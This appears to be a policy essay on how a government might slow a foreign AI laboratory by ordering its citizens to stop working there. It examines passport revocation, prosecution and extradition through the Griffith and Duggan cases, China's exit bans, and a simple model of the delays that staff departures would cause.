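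Revoking an engineer's passport is a weak way to stop the work. Many countries require foreign workers to hold a valid passport, but a host government that wants the engineer to stay can waive the requirement or issue its own travel document. A dual national can use the other passport. For other engineers, revocation mainly makes travel difficult, which may keep them in the same city as the laboratory.

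### Virgil Griffith's return to Los Angeles

The engineer faces a much greater risk by going home. Virgil Griffith, an American software developer living in Singapore, attended a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in April 2019 after the State Department refused his request for permission.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions*, Griffith and others explained at the conference how North Korea could use blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, to launder money and evade sanctions. They also answered questions from people Griffith understood to work for the North Korean government. American law forbids US persons to provide services to North Korea without a Treasury licence, which Griffith never had. He was prosecuted even though his talk, according to Blockworks' *Virgil Griffith Sentenced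 to 5 Years in Prison*, used publicly available information about open-source software.

He remained free for seven months, until November 2019, when the authorities arrested him at the airport after he flew to Los Angeles. He pleaded guilty in September 2021 to conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the same law that a President might use against a foreign AI laboratory. His lawyers asked for two years in prison, but Judge Kevin Castel found a "deliberate, willful intent" to violate the sanctions and sentenced him to 63 months, as Fortune (2022) reported. Castel also fined him $100,000.

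The case shows that the United States will imprison a citizen for technical advice given entirely in another country. It is less clear how a court would treat an AI engineer. North Korea was under heavy international sanctions because of its nuclear weapons, and Griffith knew that his help could fund them. The Singapore police also assisted the investigation, but a government that had licensed the engineer's laboratory would be unlikely to help.

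If Griffith had stayed out of the United States, prosecutors would have needed another country to hand him over. A criminal charge may therefore be only an inconvenience for an engineer who never returns. It is more serious for most people, because a charge filed in time does not expire. An engineer who spent three months on one training run could risk arrest by going home for a parent's funeral twenty years later.

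Prosecutors often keep charges secret so that the suspect will travel and can be arrested. But nobody will leave the laboratory because of a charge they don't know about, so a home state that mainly wants to stop the training run should announce the charge.

### Extradition

If the engineer stays abroad, the home state can ask the host state to extradite them. The request will usually fail where the host state permits the work, because most extradition law requires the conduct to be a crime in both states (double criminality). It will also fail if the stop order carries only civil penalties, since extradition is for crimes. Prosecutors would have little basis for a request under Senator Hawley's ban on AI research, which carries no prison term.

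American prosecutors accused a Spaniard, Alejandro Cao de Benós, of working with Griffith. Spanish police arrested him in Madrid in December 2023 and released him the same day, according to Catalan News' *Catalan on FBI most wanted list over North Korea links arrested* (2023). He said he would not be extradited because the alleged offence did not exist in Spain. His release did not settle whether he could be extradited, but he was free while Griffith was in prison over the same conference.

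Courts can apply double criminality to each charge separately. In a bribery case that Willkie (2025) describes, Spain's National Court allowed extradition to the United States on two charges and refused it on three conspiracy charges, largely because the facts did not amount to conspiracy under Spanish law. Prosecutors seeking an AI engineer's extradition might therefore look for an ordinary crime to charge as well, such as theft of trade secrets from a former employer.

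Daniel Duggan's case shows that the protection can fail. Duggan is a former US Marine pilot who became an Australian citizen and renounced his US citizenship in 2016. American prosecutors allege that he trained Chinese military pilots at a flying school in South Africa between 2009 and 2012, while he was still a US citizen, without the licence that arms-export law required. A grand jury indicted him in 2017. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, and the Attorney-General approved his extradition in December 2024.

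Duggan's main argument was that the training was not a crime in Australia when he allegedly gave it, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Duggan’s US Extradition Appeal Failed But Albanese Could Save Our Fellow Australian* (2026). Justice James Stellios rejected his challenge on 16 April 2026. According to ThePrint, the judge held that Australia's treaty with the United States did not modify the Extradition Act to require double criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries, though Duggan could still appeal.

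Much of this depends on Australian law, and the alleged work was military training for a country that Australia also regards as a threat. Australia has since made similar training an offence. A government that had approved a civilian AI project would be far less willing to cooperate with the home state. Still, double criminality may not protect an engineer in a country closely allied with the home state.

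Duggan had spent three and a half years in custody when he lost his appeal, according to AAP's *Ex-Top Gun pilot loses appeal against extradition*. If the host state's courts refuse bail, even an extradition request that eventually fails could keep an engineer out of a laboratory for longer than any training run lasts. That makes extradition more powerful than its success rate suggests, and a government could abuse it by requesting the extradition of people it has little chance of convicting.

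### How the home state would know

These penalties work only if the government knows who is on the project. Published papers, conference programmes and online profiles identify many researchers. But laboratories publish little about their largest models, and an engineer who plans to disobey can delete a profile.

Citizens sometimes identify themselves, as Griffith did when he asked for permission to travel. Americans abroad who exclude foreign earnings from US tax also have to name their employer on Form 2555, but the form doesn't show what they do there. They normally file it the year after they did the work, long after a three-month training run has ended, and tax-secrecy law restricts what the tax authorities may pass to prosecutors.

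The draft superintelligence treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect banned research. A home state acting alone could interview citizens only if they agreed or came home. It could offer rewards to informants, and engineers who had obeyed the order and left would probably know which colleagues had stayed. Intelligence agencies might know more, but they are reluctant to let courts use their evidence.

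The state might make a stop order easier to enforce by requiring every citizen who works for a foreign AI laboratory to register the employer's name. People who meant to disobey the order would not register, but prosecutors could prove a failure to register much more easily than they could prove that someone knew the size of a training run. The rule would also burden thousands of people who do nothing dangerous, so it would need a good reason and strict limits on how officials used the list.

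### Stopping people before they leave

A state avoids many of these difficulties if it acts while the engineer is still in the country, as China has begun to do. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Beijing had extended its travel-approval rule to important AI staff at private companies, some of whom previously only had to report their plans. Officials choose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just by employer or rank, and have not published a list of the jobs covered.

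Senior researchers at some companies have had to hand over their passports on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers sometimes present this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, but in practice it is an exit ban that no court reviews.

The State Council's regulation, which took effect on 15 September, is a separate measure. *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis by 宋 and 管 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that the regulation does not require everyone to seek approval before leaving the country. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out that an exit ban for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules has no fixed time limit.

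The regulation also applies to people who have already worked abroad. In Sinocism's text of Article 4, authorities may stop a citizen from leaving for six months to three years after returning to China if the person committed illegal acts abroad that endangered national security or interests. If Beijing banned its citizens from working on certain foreign AI projects, an engineer who ignored the ban and flew home to visit family could be unable to return to the laboratory. Officials would not need a criminal conviction first, and even the six-month minimum is about twice as long as the Singapore training run.

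TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows export controls, had found no implementing rules for the regulation and no reported use of it by 6 November. But China did not need the regulation to stop people from leaving. In March 2026 it reportedly imposed an exit ban on the chief executive of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, according to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing by a Japanese export-control centre. Manus had moved to Singapore, but that did not protect an executive who was in China. China later blocked the purchase.

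Chinese courts imposed exit bans in about 136,000 verdicts in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier, according to a count by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders cited in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Most presumably had nothing to do with technology. People often learn they are barred from leaving only when they reach the border.

These controls reliably stop departures but can make it harder for the state to control citizens who have already left. Tom's Hardware suggests they may discourage Chinese engineers abroad from coming home and encourage others to leave before officials add them to the list. A home state that relied on airport arrests would face the same problem, because each well-publicised arrest would give other engineers a reason to stay away.

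### Where AI researchers come from

How much a stop order would slow a foreign project depends first on how many of its staff are citizens of the home state. Laboratories do not publish this number. The best public evidence is where researchers earned their first degrees, which is only a rough guide to nationality.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The think tank treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these researchers, 47 per cent had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. The United States was still the most common place for top researchers to work, and people with Chinese or American first degrees made up 75 per cent of those at US institutions.

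Americans move abroad much less. Only about one in ten of the top researchers with undergraduate degrees from American universities worked outside the United States, according to MacroPolo (2020), and those who did were spread over many countries. There seems to be no public count of US citizens at Chinese AI laboratories. In the related chip industry, 43 Americans held senior posts at Chinese companies in 2022, but that figure does not measure how many work in AI.

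Khawam and Schnabel cite more recent figures of 38 per cent for researchers with Chinese first degrees and 72 per cent for China-educated researchers who work in the United States. Both appear in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a "version 3.0" on a different website from the original. That site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47 per cent instead of 38, so the original tracker is safer to use, although its data are four years old.

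Judging researchers' nationality by where they earned their first degree misclassifies some of them. A Chinese citizen who studied in Michigan counts as American, while a researcher who studied in Beijing and later became a US citizen counts as Chinese. The second error matters more here because China no longer regards that person as its national. Khawam and Schnabel also cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, a group that includes many US citizens.

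### The effect on a project of 500 people

To estimate the delay from these shares, suppose a foreign project has 500 technical staff, and 60 per cent of the home state's nationals among them obey the order and leave. Another 10 per cent renounce their citizenship and stay, as Gerald Yin seems to have done in the chip industry, and 30 per cent stay and disobey. All of these percentages are guesses, and the 10 per cent is probably high for a short project, given how long renunciation takes.

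Suppose a project has *N* staff, a share *h* of them are home nationals, and a share *c* of those nationals comply with the order. The project then loses *L* = *N* × *h* × *c* people. If the remaining staff work at the same pace, a job that would have taken time *T* takes *T* × *L* / (*N* − *L*) longer. The table shows this delay for a job that would have taken a year.

| Home nationals among 500 staff | Leave | Renounce and stay | Stay and disobey | Staff lost | Delay to a year's work |
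|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (few) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1.2% | 4 days |
| 50 (some) | 30 | 5 | 15 | 6% | 23 days |
| 150 (many) | 90 | 15 | 45 | 18% | 80 days |

The first row might describe Americans at a Chinese laboratory. The last row might describe Chinese citizens at an American laboratory where 200 of the staff had studied in China and 50 of those had since become US citizens.

Compliance affects the delay as much as nationality does. If only a fifth of the 150 obeyed, 30 people would leave and the delay would fall from 80 days to 23. Engineers who renounce their citizenship and engineers who disobey both keep working, so their effect on the project is the same, but the home state can still punish those who disobey.

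Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On the assumptions in the first row, ordering Americans to leave that company would delay this by about two days, so the order would make little difference unless the few Americans there were unusually important.

Some of the engineers who leave might be critical to the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of them are critical. If 300 were, a typical project of 500 would have about 30 such people. With 150 home nationals on the staff, about nine of the 30 would be nationals, and five or six would leave. An average delay would then be a poor guide to the project's loss, because it might manage easily without most of them but struggle badly without one particular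 person.

Suppose four people on the project know how to rescue a failing training run. If each has an 18 per cent chance of leaving, as in the last row, the project has a 55 per cent chance of losing at least one of them and about a one in a thousand chance of losing all four. These odds assume that the four decide independently. Losing all four would be more likely at a laboratory whose specialists were old classmates from the same country.

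The loss also depends on when people leave. Once a training run has started, its length depends mostly on the chips, and a small team can keep them running. Losing 90 people on day 60 might not delay the run at all. Their departure would do more damage to the design of the next model, so a state that wants to slow a foreign project should order people out early, before it knows exactly what the project will become.

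### If China gave the same order

International law gives China the same power over its nationals in California that it gives the United States over Americans in Hangzhou, but the table suggests that China could do far more with it. If the United States ordered its citizens out of Chinese laboratories, it would gain a few days and give China a precedent for withdrawing a large part of the American AI workforce.

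China would still have to persuade them to leave. Many Chinese engineers in the United States have permanent residence, spouses with jobs and children in American schools, and some do not want to go back. China's threats would be strongest against people with property or relatives at home. Washington could offer secure residence to anyone who refused the order, and those who eventually became US citizens would leave China's jurisdiction. A badly designed order could therefore leave China with fewer of its own engineers than before.

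American policy could make it easier for China to get its engineers to stop working abroad. Khawam and Schnabel recount reports that officials had considered barring foreign employees at US laboratories from the most advanced models, until industry objected. An engineer who expects to lose that access has less reason to defy an order from home.

The danger of retaliation depends on what the United States is doing at home. If it had halted large training runs there, it would lose little when Chinese engineers left American laboratories, because their projects would already have stopped. If it kept training while ordering its citizens to stop work in China, a matching order from Beijing could set it back by months. A state can therefore use this power most safely if it has accepted the same limits at home. If both governments wanted a halt, each could withdraw its nationals from projects in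 third countries, which would make it harder for engineers to avoid the ban by moving.

### Replacing the engineers who leave

The laboratory would hire replacements. If the project that lost 90 people hired 60 equally good engineers after three months, the delay would fall from 80 days to about 35. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because new staff take time to learn the system. Engineers from countries with no stop order would be in demand, and some engineers who had obeyed the order might quietly give advice by phone.

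AI could also do some of the lost work. To finish on time, the 410 people who remained would each have to get 22 per cent more done. With 470 left, each would have to get just over 6 per cent more done, and with 494, about 1 per cent. Better coding tools could plausibly make up the smaller losses, perhaps within a few months.

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, but people still direct much of the work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88 per cent of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International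 reported.

The 88 per cent figure shows that DeepMind still needs engineers, but it doesn't show how many. One person who spends a minute approving each change counts as a contributor to all of them. If a laboratory can run with fewer engineers, it can more easily replace those who leave, and a stop order on ordinary staff will achieve less each year.

The few people who choose the experiments and judge the results may become more important at the same time. A home state could concentrate on them, but it would need to identify them. A laboratory that feared losing them could also pay them enough to cover any fine.

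Washington could also cut off a foreign laboratory's access to the American models it relies on for coding, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did for users of two models in June 2026. This might slow the laboratory more than losing a few engineers would, and nobody would have to resign. It would work poorly against a Chinese laboratory that could use its own models.
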